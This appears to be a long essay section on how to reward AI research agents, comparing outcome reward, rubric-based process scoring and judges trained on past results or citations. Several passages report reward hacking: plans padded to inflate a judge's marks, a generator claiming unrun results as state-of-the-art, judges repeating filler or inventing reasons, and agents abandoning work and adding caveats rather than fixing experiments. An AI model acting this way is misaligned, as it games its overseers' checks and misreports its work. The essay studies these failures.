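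TTT-Discover also starts new attempts from promising earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the two changes separately on a task that required fast code for a graphics chip. The table shows the best program's running time in microseconds. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| What training maximises | Every attempt starts afresh | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
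| No training | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Reward weighted towards the best | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Ordinary outcome reward added almost nothing in either column, which matches the Stanford result. Training that favoured the best attempts cut the time by a further 42%, but only when the model could build on earlier solutions. These are single runs on one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say more tuning might improve the weaker versions. Still, this is good evidence that outcome reward can produce discoveries when developers design it to.

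The full method also improved the best known bounds on two mathematical problems, including one posed by Paul Erdős in 1955, and produced programs that would have won two past programming contests. It did not beat the best existing results on a third mathematical problem or in a second chip-programming contest. In biology, it improved a standard method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity. But Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed that result, warned that better scores on such tests may not lead to new biological insights.

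TTT-Discover makes the model better at one problem, and its developers say the model is only a means to the solution. They don't test whether it also improves on other problems, as a capable researcher would need to. The method also requires a reward that rises gradually with quality, and they leave problems without a reliable score to future work. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a variant closer to training research judgement. It trains only a small model that suggests what to change, while a larger, fixed model writes the full solution. But it also trains on one problem at a time, using a program that can score every solution.

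### Open questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no such program. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could use GPUs, the web and several AI reviewers.

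The agents handled all the engineering. They repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, but experts rejected the papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software, had similar faults. The same group had earlier seen an agent build and release a phone app by itself, so the difficulty seems to lie in open-ended research rather than long projects in general.

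The two agents started with good ideas but tested them badly, often on small or artificial datasets. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no solution existed, although it had 110 hours left. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats to the paper instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

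One could take this as support for outcome reward in research. Frontier models have trained extensively on tasks with checkable answers, and that training evidently did not teach them to do open-ended research. If skill at mathematics and code doesn't carry over, perhaps models have to practise research itself and find out whether their ideas work.

But a judge can see most of these faults without knowing whether an idea worked. Examples are a dataset too small to support a conclusion, or an agent that ignores a serious criticism or abandons an approach after one weak test. Outcome reward would penalise such an agent only indirectly, when its idea failed. Other faults are harder to judge this way. Kirgis and colleagues also blame a lack of creativity after the first ideas failed, though some of their collaborators blame poor reasoning or an early fixation on one approach.

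AI reviewers noticed many of the same weaknesses as the experts, so Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility of using them as a source of reward. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

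## The argument that scoring the process is enough

If AI reviewers can find many of the same weaknesses as experts, a developer could use the AI's scores as the reward and ignore whether the agent's ideas work. The argument is that good research follows recognisable standards, such as fair baselines, enough runs and conclusions that fit the data, and that a competent judge can check these without knowing how the study turned out. An agent that learns to meet these standards should do research that succeeds as often as its field allows.

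That conclusion holds only if the standards cover more than method. A study succeeds only if its idea is good and its experiment can show that the idea works. Suppose 20% of an agent's ideas are good, and its careless experiments detect half of them. The agent then succeeds 10% of the time. Training in careful method might raise detection to 90% and the success rate to 18%. To get past 20%, the agent has to propose better ideas, so the judge must be able to recognise better ideas as well as careful method.

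### Trusting a method before seeing the result

In 2022, Ought argued for supervising process, pointing out that people trust a lot of work because they understand the reasoning behind it, even when they haven't seen results from similar work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because it had well-understood parts and a well-understood deployment plan. Archaeologists date the first stone tools by the age of the sediment around them.

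Ought proposed training AI systems this way by dividing a long task into short ones that make sense by themselves. A system asked whether iron supplements would help someone could clarify the question, search for studies, discard any that were irrelevant or badly designed, and summarise the rest. People could demonstrate each step or grade the system's attempts. Ought expected the method to work for tasks whose outcomes take decades to appear, such as government policy, and to give the system no outcome measure to game.

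Ought also admits that, on any single metric, a developer could "almost always do better through end-to-end training". The developer would start with the separate steps, then adjust them all together to raise one overall score, and the steps would gradually lose their individual meaning. Similarly, in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end replaced more structured ones. Ought hoped that better process-based systems would reduce the pressure to train end to end.

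For research agents, this admission matters only to the extent that validation accuracy measures good research. It measures it poorly, and an agent that maximises it may be a worse researcher. The telescope example is a bigger problem for the argument. Engineers could trust the telescope's parts because they already knew how such parts behaved, but a new research idea usually has at least one untested part, and careful method can't establish in advance whether that part will work.

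### Scoring steps when the answer is known

Early comparisons of process and outcome rewards used math problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that both kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong answers. Getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated that feedback. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used harder problems and found that a model trained on marks for each step was better at picking the best of many solutions than one trained on final answers.

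Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *ToolComp*, made a similar comparison for agents that answer questions by combining tools such as web search, a calculator and Python. They trained some judges on marks for each step and others on marks for whole attempts, then had the judges rank attempts at the same question. Judges trained on steps ranked a correct attempt first more often, by 19% when the attempts came from an untuned model and 11% when they came from a fine-tuned one. The study tested how well the judges ranked attempts, but didn't use them to train an agent.

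In *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a search agent with rewards for the quality of its queries, the evidence it extracted and its answers. It beat Search-R1, a search agent trained with outcome reward, on five tests, and it learned from 5,000 examples, while Search-R1 had needed 90,000.

However, a reward for each step can beat outcome reward while still depending on results. A common way to score a step automatically is to have the model continue from it many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. The agent then learns which steps helped, which it couldn't learn from a single score at the end, but the step scores still come from outcomes. These comparisons are therefore better evidence for giving detailed feedback than for leaving results out.

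The tasks also had known answers. In mathematics, checking every step amounts to checking the outcome, but a research idea can fail even when every step is sound.

Even judging single steps was hard for the models of 2024. Nath and colleagues had models choose between a faulty step and a person's correction of it. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, picked the correction 80% of the time, and the weakest picked it 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Current models are probably better at this.

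### Marking research plans against a rubric

Goel and colleagues applied process scoring to research plans, including plans in medicine, where learning by trial and error could harm people. Their training worked as follows:

1. A language model read a published paper and picked out up to three insights. For each one, it wrote a research goal, 15 rubric items and a model answer.
2. A second language model cut each rubric to ten items and kept the best goal from each paper. Machine-learning papers supplied 6,872 training goals, and the team built similar collections from medical papers and from preprints in eight other subject areas.
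3. The model in training, Qwen3-30B, wrote eight plans for the same goal.
4. A frozen copy of that model marked the plans, and group-relative training made the better ones more likely.

The copy was no more capable than the planner, but it had the rubric and a reference answer. It first listed the plan's weaknesses. Then, for each rubric item, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. The plan had to meet the item fully, give specific details, contain no overlooked flaws, justify its choices, avoid needless cost, raise no ethical problems and be consistent throughout. An item counted only if the copy found no violations.

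Longer plans cover more items, so the team limited them to 750 words, although the model could think for longer before writing. Plans over the limit lost a full point. A plan that satisfied seven of its ten items scored 0.7, or −0.3 if it was too long.

Twenty-five experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 machine-learning goals, with three experts assigned to each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the other plan for 2. The trained model's plans scored an average of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 before training. A jury of three frontier models graded plans in all the fields. The paper's abstract reports a relative improvement of 12–22%, while its main results give 10–15%.

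These results support the claim that research has recognisable standards. The experts rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan. Training only on medical goals improved the model's machine-learning plans by 15%, so some of what it learned must apply across fields.

The judge, a frozen copy of the model, was less reliable. Experts found the trained model's plans more thorough, but they rated them more feasible than the original model's only 36% of the time and clearer to carry out 44% of the time. As training continued, the judge's marks for efficiency rose, while those from Claude 4 Sonnet fell. Claude 4 Sonnet was a stronger model that had helped select the rubric items, but its marks did not count towards the reward. After about 120 training steps, the two models' overall scores also diverged. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the judge's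 marks, a known risk when agents write proposals for a judge. The team therefore used the model from step 100.

It relied on Claude 4 Sonnet's marks to choose that point, but when Claude picked the better of two plans, its choice matched that of most experts only 50% of the time, about the same as guessing. GPT-5 Thinking's choice matched theirs 75% of the time.

*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model could infer 31% of Goel and colleagues' machine-learning rubric items from the research goal alone, so a planner could earn those marks by restating the goal. *PaperGym* drew each question from a paper's goal and background, and the rubric largely from the paper's method and experimental design, leaving out numerical results. This reduced the share of items that could be inferred from the goal to 3.7%.

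They also used each rubric twice. First, a copy of the model that could see the rubric predicted each next token of the planner's own draft, and the planner learned to match those predictions, which gave it guidance on every word of the plan. The planner then went through group-relative training, with the rubric score as the reward. Together, the two steps raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests from 33.7 to 38.6, while the rubric reward alone raised it to 35.9. GPT-5.1 scored 54.5 without any of this training.

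The same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the rubric items, measured how many of them a planner could infer, and graded the five tests. Some of the gain may therefore reflect that model's criteria for a good plan.

Both teams also trained models to imitate good plans, which worked badly. Training on a judge's scores evidently taught the models something that imitation did not. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, a small model satisfied 12% of rubric items before training, 3% after imitating example answers and 30% after training on rubric scores. Imitation slightly lowered the average score of Wang and colleagues' largest model.

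Wang and colleagues' reward, like Goel and colleagues', is results-blind in the strict sense. But Wang and colleagues' change to the rubrics probably lets in more information about other people's results. Suppose researchers want to train a large model with less compute, and their solution is to start with a small one and grow it. A rubric item requiring a fair comparison of compute could apply to any solution. An item requiring the planner to grow a small model is much harder to guess, but it rewards the idea the researchers kept, probably because it worked. It would also mark down a planner who had a better idea.

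### Marking experiments and research decisions

A research agent also has to run experiments and respond to what happens. Falck and colleagues trained their replication agent, Faraday, on entire experiments, each limited to an hour and one-seventh of a GPU. The 242 training tasks came from machine-learning papers and the 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric without seeing the original figure, so that it would cover the paper's claims and not details such as the range of an axis. The judge was a coding agent with ten minutes to inspect Faraday's files and rerun its code. Falck and colleagues averaged three of its verdicts to reduce noise. They also had it estimate how much each of Faraday's turns had contributed, and turns with higher estimates had more influence on training.

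Faraday is a fairly small model that directs a much larger one, GPT-5.5, to write code. According to the judge, Faraday outperformed both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without Faraday on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of the new tasks. Automatically rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions did not close the gap.

Falck and colleagues compared the judge's rankings with those of experts on tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed about them. The rank correlation between the judge and the experts was only 0.19, but the experts' correlation with each other was only 0.30. In a separate test of 41 attempts in which the judge strongly favoured Faraday, experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29. This gives the judge some support, but it doesn't show that people would prefer Faraday's work on average.

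Faraday's reward did depend partly on results, since two of its five marks were for matching the published figure and supporting the paper's claim. Faraday led its rivals on both of those marks and on the depth of its experiments. It tied with Claude on integrity and on implementing the method faithfully. So it is unclear how well Faraday would have done if Falck and colleagues had trained it only on the three marks that don't depend on results. Replication also gives an agent little practice in choosing ideas, because someone else has already chosen one that worked.

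In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to choose the next step in a research project. They collected the history of code changes behind 599 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. From these histories, a language model reconstructed 13,271 research decisions, such as adding an experiment or replacing part of a method. The original researchers later abandoned or replaced about 24% of these decisions.

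The team trained Qwen3-8B to imitate these decisions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The model saw a project's earlier decisions and proposed the next one. It earned up to two points for changing the same part of the project as the researchers had, and up to two more for making the same kind of change. Its average score rose from 1.20 to 1.51 out of 4 during reinforcement learning.

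This reward doesn't depend on whether a decision worked. Proposing something that the researchers tried and later abandoned earns as much as proposing something they kept. But the researchers had often seen earlier results when they made their decisions, and all the projects led to papers at a selective conference. The reward is also higher for decisions that match the researchers' own, so a better decision than theirs would usually score lower.

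Gong and colleagues also found that these histories contain information that papers leave out. They had a model write general advice from either the histories or the finished papers, then gave that advice to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and had it predict researchers' next decisions early in a project. Its average score was 1.62 with advice from the histories, and 1.33 with either advice from the papers or no advice. Rubrics written from papers may also leave out much of what researchers know about choosing the next step.

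| Training | What earned reward | Did results affect the reward? | Did the team run the studies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Rubric items that a plan satisfied | Only through papers used to write the rubrics | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Rubric items that a plan satisfied | Only through papers used to write the rubrics | No |
| Falck and colleagues | A judge's five marks for a replication | Yes, two of the five marks | Yes |
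| Gong and colleagues | Similarity to researchers' next decision | Only through the researchers' choices and the selection of papers | No |

### Judging plans without running them

The obvious objection to the planning experiments is that a plan can impress a judge and still fail. Goel and colleagues asked experts which plan would lead to better results, and the experts chose the trained model's plan 73% of the time. But these choices were forecasts, and experts forecast poorly in Si and colleagues' study of 43 ideas. Wang and colleagues relied on scores from language models, and Gong and colleagues measured agreement with past decisions. None of the three teams tested whether training made its model's ideas work more often.

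One reason to score plans instead of testing them is that testing takes more time. Experts in Goel and colleagues' study spent 225 hours reading and comparing 200 plans. Carrying out all 200 would take 20,600 hours if each took 103 hours, the average in Si and colleagues' study.

The gap matters because training could improve the plans while making the ideas worse. The trained model's plans were more complicated than the original model's, and complicated ideas can fail in more ways. If the judge undervalues simplicity, training would keep pushing the planner toward more complicated plans.

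A supporter of process scoring can reply that many of the improvements are valuable whether or not an idea works. Experts preferred the trained model's plans 73% of the time on soundness, a criterion that included checking for alternative explanations. Readers learn more from a study that makes these checks, even if the idea fails. This is a good reply if the aim is reliable research, but it doesn't show that agents will find more ideas that work.

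Goel and colleagues also leave the choice of goals to people, who can discard unnecessary steps before carrying out a plan. An agent used this way needs less research judgement, but it still needs some, because most goals can be approached in several ways and the agent has to pick one.

Faraday, a research agent, provides some evidence from experiments it actually ran. Falck and colleagues had a language model invent 20 variations on published studies, each with a different dataset or claim, so there was no published figure to match. The judge preferred Faraday's work to GPT-5.5's on 19 of them. But nobody had checked this judge against human opinion on invented tasks, and Faraday didn't come up with the claims it tested.

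### What the models had already learned from outcomes

Another objection is that these teams started with models, Qwen3 and its successors, that had already received outcome reward on mathematics and code. Even if process scores made them excellent researchers, this would not show that a model can become capable without any outcome reward. Process scoring depends on the ability to tell a sound step from a faulty one, and that ability might have come from outcome reward.

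*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn to find faulty steps in a solution when it is rewarded only for its verdict on the whole. The model was given worked solutions to problems. For each one, it reasoned at length, labelled every step as valid or invalid, and judged the whole solution. It earned 1 if that verdict was right and 0 otherwise, and the step labels earned nothing. After training on 3,200 solutions, a four-billion-parameter model's score for finding the first faulty step in mathematical solutions rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 without special training.

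The model improved at checking steps because attempts that found the faulty step were more likely to reach the right verdict, so training made that kind of checking more common. Fan and colleagues express the idea as a lower bound:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the model's reasoning Z adds about which steps are valid (Y), beyond its first impression R. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D before the model reasons. H_b(P_e) is a penalty that grows as the share of wrong verdicts, P_e, rises towards one half. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even with exact knowledge of which steps are valid. All terms are in bits.

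Suppose half of a set of mathematical solutions are correct and the model can't tell which at first, so H(D | R) is 1 bit. If it gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, the penalty is 0.29. If knowing which steps are valid would leave only 0.10 bits of uncertainty, then

1 − 0.29 − 0.10 = 0.61

The model's reasoning must therefore contain at least 0.61 bits of information about the steps.

Now suppose a model predicts whether research ideas will work, and 30% of them do. The initial uncertainty is 0.88 bits. Knowing that every step is sound might still leave 0.80, and if a quarter of the predictions are wrong, the penalty is 0.81:

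0.88 − 0.81 − 0.80 = −0.73

Information can't be negative, so the bound guarantees nothing here. The model might still learn to check the steps, but it could also improve its predictions in other ways.

Fan and colleagues expect the effect to weaken when steps only loosely determine the outcome. When they trained the same model on tasks where agents use tools over many turns, its accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Earlier outcome training may therefore explain much of a model's skill at checking calculations and code, but less of its skill at judging research.

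Goel and colleagues' experiments also provide some evidence on the other side. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, before DeepSeek-R1 popularised outcome reward for reasoning. The share of rubric items that Llama's plans satisfied rose from 4.9% to 18.5%. But Llama's marks were too lenient for it to judge its own plans, so the team used Qwen3-30B as the judge, and Llama could have benefited indirectly from outcome training through Qwen's marks. Meta may also have selected some of Llama's training examples because their answers were correct, which would be a form of outcome reward.

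The team also compared two versions of a small Qwen3 model, one of which had learned to reason at length, especially in mathematics and code. After rubric training, both wrote plans of about the same quality. If earlier outcome training were responsible for the gains, the version with more of it should have done better. This is a weak test, because both versions probably had some outcome training and the runs were short.

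A more practical reply is that developers can start from models that outcome training has already made good at mathematics and code. They need to decide whether to reward those models for successful research ideas as well. Process scores could be enough for such a model even if they could never have produced it. They might also be cheaper, since a developer could use outcome reward on mathematics to train a judge that checks steps, then have it score research without seeing whether the ideas worked.

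This reply depends on how much research judgement the starting model already has. Goel and colleagues say their training may mainly draw out planning abilities the model already had. If so, process scores could make an agent use its existing judgement more consistently, but an agent that had never learned which ideas tend to work would need to learn that from another source.

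## Judges trained on the results of past studies

A developer can train a judge model on how ideas fared in past studies, then reward the research agent according to the judge's rating of each new idea, before anyone tries it. The agent's own results never affect its reward, but it still learns indirectly from other people's successes.

### How to build the judge

1. Collect pairs of ideas that someone has tested on the same problem, and remove the results from their descriptions.
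2. Label each pair with the idea that did better.
3. Train a model to pick the winner from the two descriptions.
4. Have the agent propose several ideas for one task, and let the model compare every pair of them. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

With four ideas there are six pairwise comparisons, and an idea that beats two of the other three earns a reward of 0.67. Group-relative training then makes the model more likely to produce the winning ideas.

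The average reward in every group is exactly one half, because each comparison has one winner and one loser. The average therefore stays the same whether the agent's ideas are getting better or worse, so the developer needs a separate test to tell which.

A judge that predicts winners also ignores how much an idea wins by. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that always scores 0.6 and a rival that scores 0.61 slightly more than half the time and 0 otherwise. Such a judge would steer the agent towards the rival, which wins more often but averages only 0.31.

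### Predicting which idea will work better

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used results from AI conference papers to train a judge to predict which of two research ideas would do better. They took both ideas in a pair from the same paper, so that differences in set-up would not decide the winner. Each pair was compared on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on most of them. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The judge could also search for earlier papers.

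The fine-tuned judge picked the better idea 77% of the time. A prediction counted as correct only if the judge picked the better idea in both orders of presentation. A model that guessed separately for each order would score 25%, and one that picked an idea at random and kept that choice in both orders would score 50%. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 50%.

The team also gave 45 of the harder pairs to 25 experts in language processing, with five experts judging each pair. The majority opinion was right on 22 pairs and the judge on 29, a gap that could be chance. Using only the best expert for each topic raised the experts' score to 27, but this overstates their ability, because the team chose the best experts by their scores on the same pairs. The experts also spent only nine minutes on each prediction, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the task is hard than that the judge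 is better.

For a final test, Wen and colleagues used 35 unpublished ideas from Si's project on AI-generated ideas, all of which researchers had already carried out. They compared each new idea with its baseline and dropped ties, which left 33 pairs. The judge picked the winner in 21 of them, or 63.6%. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could be from about 45% to 80%. The team doesn't report how often the new idea won. If the baseline won 21 times, a judge that always chose the baseline would have done as well.

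A much smaller model can learn the same task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) builds 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which list the scores of competing methods. After training, an eight-billion-parameter model reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

Mule and colleagues also rewarded some versions of the judge for reasoning their way to the right verdict. One of these stopped reasoning partway through training and, when the team penalised short answers, repeated a few sentences before giving its verdict. Another often justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates. Outcome reward can teach a model to check its reasoning steps when the answer depends on them. Here, though, it could improve the verdicts without improving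 the reasons, so a research agent would learn little from this judge's explanations.

Both teams suggest using their judges as a reward, but neither trained an idea generator that way. The experiments that did so used judges trained on citations.

### Training an idea generator on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. Their judge read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one paper, receiving a reward of 1 in training if it picked the more cited one. The most accurate version picked correctly 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training.

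They then used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator. The generator read the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and wrote a title and abstract for a follow-up study. Its reward was the share of comparisons its idea won against other ideas for the same paper.

Tong and colleagues evaluated the trained generator by asking three language models whether its idea or the original model's had more potential impact. They did not carry out any of the ideas. The trained generator won the majority vote 81.5% of the time. A generator trained with an ordinary, untuned model as its judge won 73.0% of the time, so much of the gain came from training against any judge. Training the judge on citation data added 8.5 points on these papers and 12.5 on papers published later.

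Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, criticise this design because the judge compares papers with different goals and can be influenced by the wording of results in an abstract. They instead extracted a research goal and an idea from each paper, without the findings, and trained a model to predict which of five levels of yearly citations the paper had reached. The model was right 48.0% of the time, against 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. Using its predictions as the reward for training an idea generator raised the share of ideas that language models rated as impactful from 31% to 52%. Among these evaluators, GPT-4.1 approved 82% of the trained generator's ideas and GPT-5.1 only 20%, although both preferred them to the original model's.

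### Why citations measure attention

A citation records that another author mentioned a paper. That author may have used the paper's method, reported better results or argued that it was wrong. Papers on popular topics get more citations than equally sound papers on less popular ones, and a widely used dataset may get thousands even if it contains no idea that could work or fail. Kale and colleagues add that citations can reflect the advantages of well-known institutions.

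In one example from Tong and colleagues, their trained judge chose a paper on an algorithm for training language models over one on generating training data. One of its reasons was that such algorithms stay in use longer than ways of producing data. This is a sensible basis for predicting what other researchers will read, but it doesn't address whether either method works.

Training on citations also made the judge 11.8 percentage points better at predicting reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference and 8.2 points better at predicting online attention. Tong and colleagues see this as a sign of general scientific judgement, but the gains would be just as likely if the judge had learned what appeals to researchers. They did not test whether the more cited method performed better.

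Citations carry some information about success, since researchers tend to stop building on methods that don't work for them. But a careful ablation that finds no effect may save a team weeks of work and still attract few citations. An agent rewarded for expected citations would learn not to propose studies likely to have dull results.

Other judges are trained more directly on people's opinions. *AlphaResearch* (2025) trained one on conference reviewers' ratings, and *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) used the prestige of the venues where papers appeared. *TIGER* (2026) trained judges on individual researchers' preferences. These judges could all help an agent write proposals that people like, but only judges trained on measured results learn directly from whether ideas worked.

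### Whether an untrained model could do the job

A developer would not need to train a judge if current models already had good research judgement. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this at Anthropic in *TASTE*, using proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them out of five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher scored one at least two points higher than the other and felt strongly confident.

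Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 48% of the time, rising to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and the other models were close to chance. Models often favoured the proposal that answered the prompt more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this.

The test measures whether a model shares researchers' preferences, but researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Experiments could settle many of these, but not the further 21% that they attribute to researchers weighing importance, novelty and tractability differently.

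Models do much better at predicting citations. Without special training, GPT-5.4 picked the more cited paper in 81.6% of Tong and colleagues' pairs. That task is easier, since published papers on different topics differ more obviously than proposals by the same model. Still, a model may be able to predict what researchers cite without being able to predict which proposal an experienced researcher would choose. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, eight models often chose directions that the original researchers had not recommended, and many of these choices stayed the same when the order of the options changed.

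In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models proposed many of the same tasks and general methods as the papers, but rarely the same specific approaches. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from models rated the models' proposals below the papers, with the largest gap on expected success.

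Models are improving quickly at a different part of research judgement, designing experiments and interpreting their results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives models a fixed research problem and measures how much computing they need to reach a given score. By this measure, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But these models see a result after each experiment, whereas a judge has to score an idea before there are any results.

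### The failures that nobody published

The scientific literature is a biased source of training data because researchers seldom publish ideas that fail. Wen and colleagues' pairs contain losing ideas, but many of these are baselines that earlier papers had presented as successes, so the judge was trained on few of the hopeless ideas that an agent might propose.

If researchers publish the same small share of every kind of failure, a judge will overestimate all ideas but may still rank them correctly. The ranking can be wrong if they publish a smaller share of some kinds of failure than of others. Suppose researchers try 1,000 simple ideas and 1,000 elaborate ones, and publish 90% of their successes. They publish 10% of the failed simple ideas but only 1% of the failed elaborate ones, because they can always blame an elaborate idea's failure on the implementation.

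| | Simple ideas | Elaborate ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that worked | 500 | 100 |
| Published successes | 450 | 90 |
| Published failures | 50 | 9 |
| Success rate in print | 90% | 91% |

The simple ideas are five times as likely to work, but the judge would learn to rate elaborate ideas slightly higher. Training it on more published papers would only make it more confident in that ranking.

Training a judge on a complete record of experiments avoids the filtering that journals introduce. Lee and colleagues trained their judge on programs that AI agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks, using the scores the programs earned when run. No journal had filtered these programs, although the dataset leaves out near-ties. Laboratories that run many agents could keep similar records of their own failed studies. Developers most need a judge when each study takes weeks, but the records will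 contain the fewest studies of that kind.

### Ideas unlike past ones

A judge trained on past results can be badly wrong about new kinds of ideas. The table compares each judge's accuracy on a fairly familiar test with its accuracy on a less familiar one.

| Judge | Familiar test | Accuracy | Less familiar test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Later conference papers | 77.0% | Unpublished ideas | 63.6% |
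| Mule and colleagues | Language-processing leaderboards | 77.1% | Leaderboards in other fields | 45.7% |
| Lee and colleagues | New pairs, often with familiar programs | 79.4% | Pairs of programs it had never seen | 71.5% |
| Tong and colleagues | Physics, after training on all fields | 81.2% | Physics, after training on computer science only | 70.9% |

Some of these drops have other causes. Mule and colleagues kept near-ties in their test on other fields, which made it harder, and GPT-5's accuracy also fell, from 61.1% to 46.0%. But the trained judge had led GPT-5 by 16 points in its own field, language processing, and lost that lead outside it, so what it had learned was apparently of little use elsewhere. Mule and colleagues' best version did better on Wen and colleagues' test set, which covers several areas of AI, scoring 67.5%.

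A judge need not lose much accuracy as time passes. Tong and colleagues' judge was as accurate on papers from 2025 as on papers from its training period. But citation habits may change more slowly than the facts about which methods work. Suppose that growing a small model into a large one fails for years, until a change in training methods makes it work. A judge trained before the change would keep giving the idea low marks.

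A judge that gives low scores to unusual ideas would often be right. Zhong and colleagues found that proposals that resembled no human paper received the worst ratings, which suggests that most were weak rather than overlooked opportunities. But those ratings were themselves forecasts by experts, and an agent that learned to avoid unusual ideas would also avoid the few good ones.

### Exploiting a fixed judge

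All these tests measure a judge's accuracy on ideas that nobody wrote to score well with it. During training, the agent changes its proposals to win more of the judge's comparisons, and it will find whatever features the judge overvalues.

Suppose an agent proposes four equally good ideas and falsely claims that experiments have already confirmed one of them. If the judge always prefers the idea with this claim, that idea wins all three of its comparisons and gets a reward of 1. The other three beat one another about equally often and get about a third each. The idea with the false claim then has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes such claims more common although the ideas are no better.

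Something like this appears in a sample from Kale and colleagues' generator. Asked to propose a way to detect when someone shows a face-recognition system a fake face, the trained generator described a method and wrote that it achieved "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had run it. One sample is weak evidence, and the generator could have picked up the phrase in the first stage of its training, when it learned to imitate papers. *TIGER* guards against such claims by instructing its generators to keep expected outcomes explicitly hypothetical.

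Other shortcuts are harder to remove. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest features that their judge might rely on, and kept 289 for testing. On average, the judge was right 81.3% of the time when the winning idea had the feature and 68.5% when it didn't. A preference for ideas tailored to a specific domain was among the worst, with accuracy falling from 80.6% to 62.0% when the winning idea wasn't tailored in this way. The judge still did better than chance in these cases, so Wen and colleagues reasonably call it a robust predictor. It is less safe as a reward, because an agent can learn to describe every idea as specialised.

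A rubric judge can fail in the same way, as it did for Goel and colleagues when longer training produced plans that a stronger model rated lower. The developer can check for this by having a second judge, trained on different studies, score a sample of proposals, and by stopping training when the two judges diverge. But if both judges learned from the same literature, they may share the same errors. It is more reliable to test a random sample of the agent's proposals in experiments and see whether high-scoring ideas still do better. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation lacks such experiments, and Kale and colleagues also relied on language models' opinions.

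Ignoring the judge when it is unsure could also help. Lee and colleagues' judge was right 95.2% of the time on the 38% of pairs where it was most confident, and a developer could treat the remaining pairs as ties. But no agent had written the programs in those pairs to fool this judge, and training could produce proposals that the judge confidently misjudges.

### Refreshing the judge with the agent's own results

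The natural remedy for a stale or exploited judge is to run some of the agent's ideas and retrain the judge on the results. More reasoning by the judge can't replace these runs, because only running something adds information. Lee and colleagues prove that a judge that predicts how two programs will run can never beat the best decision that the code and the task description support, however long it reasons.

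The developer also has to choose which ideas to test. If the developer tests only ideas that the judge scored highly, the results will reveal scores that were too high but never scores that were too low. Also testing some low-scoring ideas, chosen at random, would correct both errors.

Refreshing the judge this way brings the agent's own results closer to its reward. Suppose the judge gives an idea a probability p of working, and that this opinion carries as much weight as k past studies. The agent then tests the idea n times and it works s times. A simple way to update the judge's score is

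new score = (k × p + s) / (k + n)

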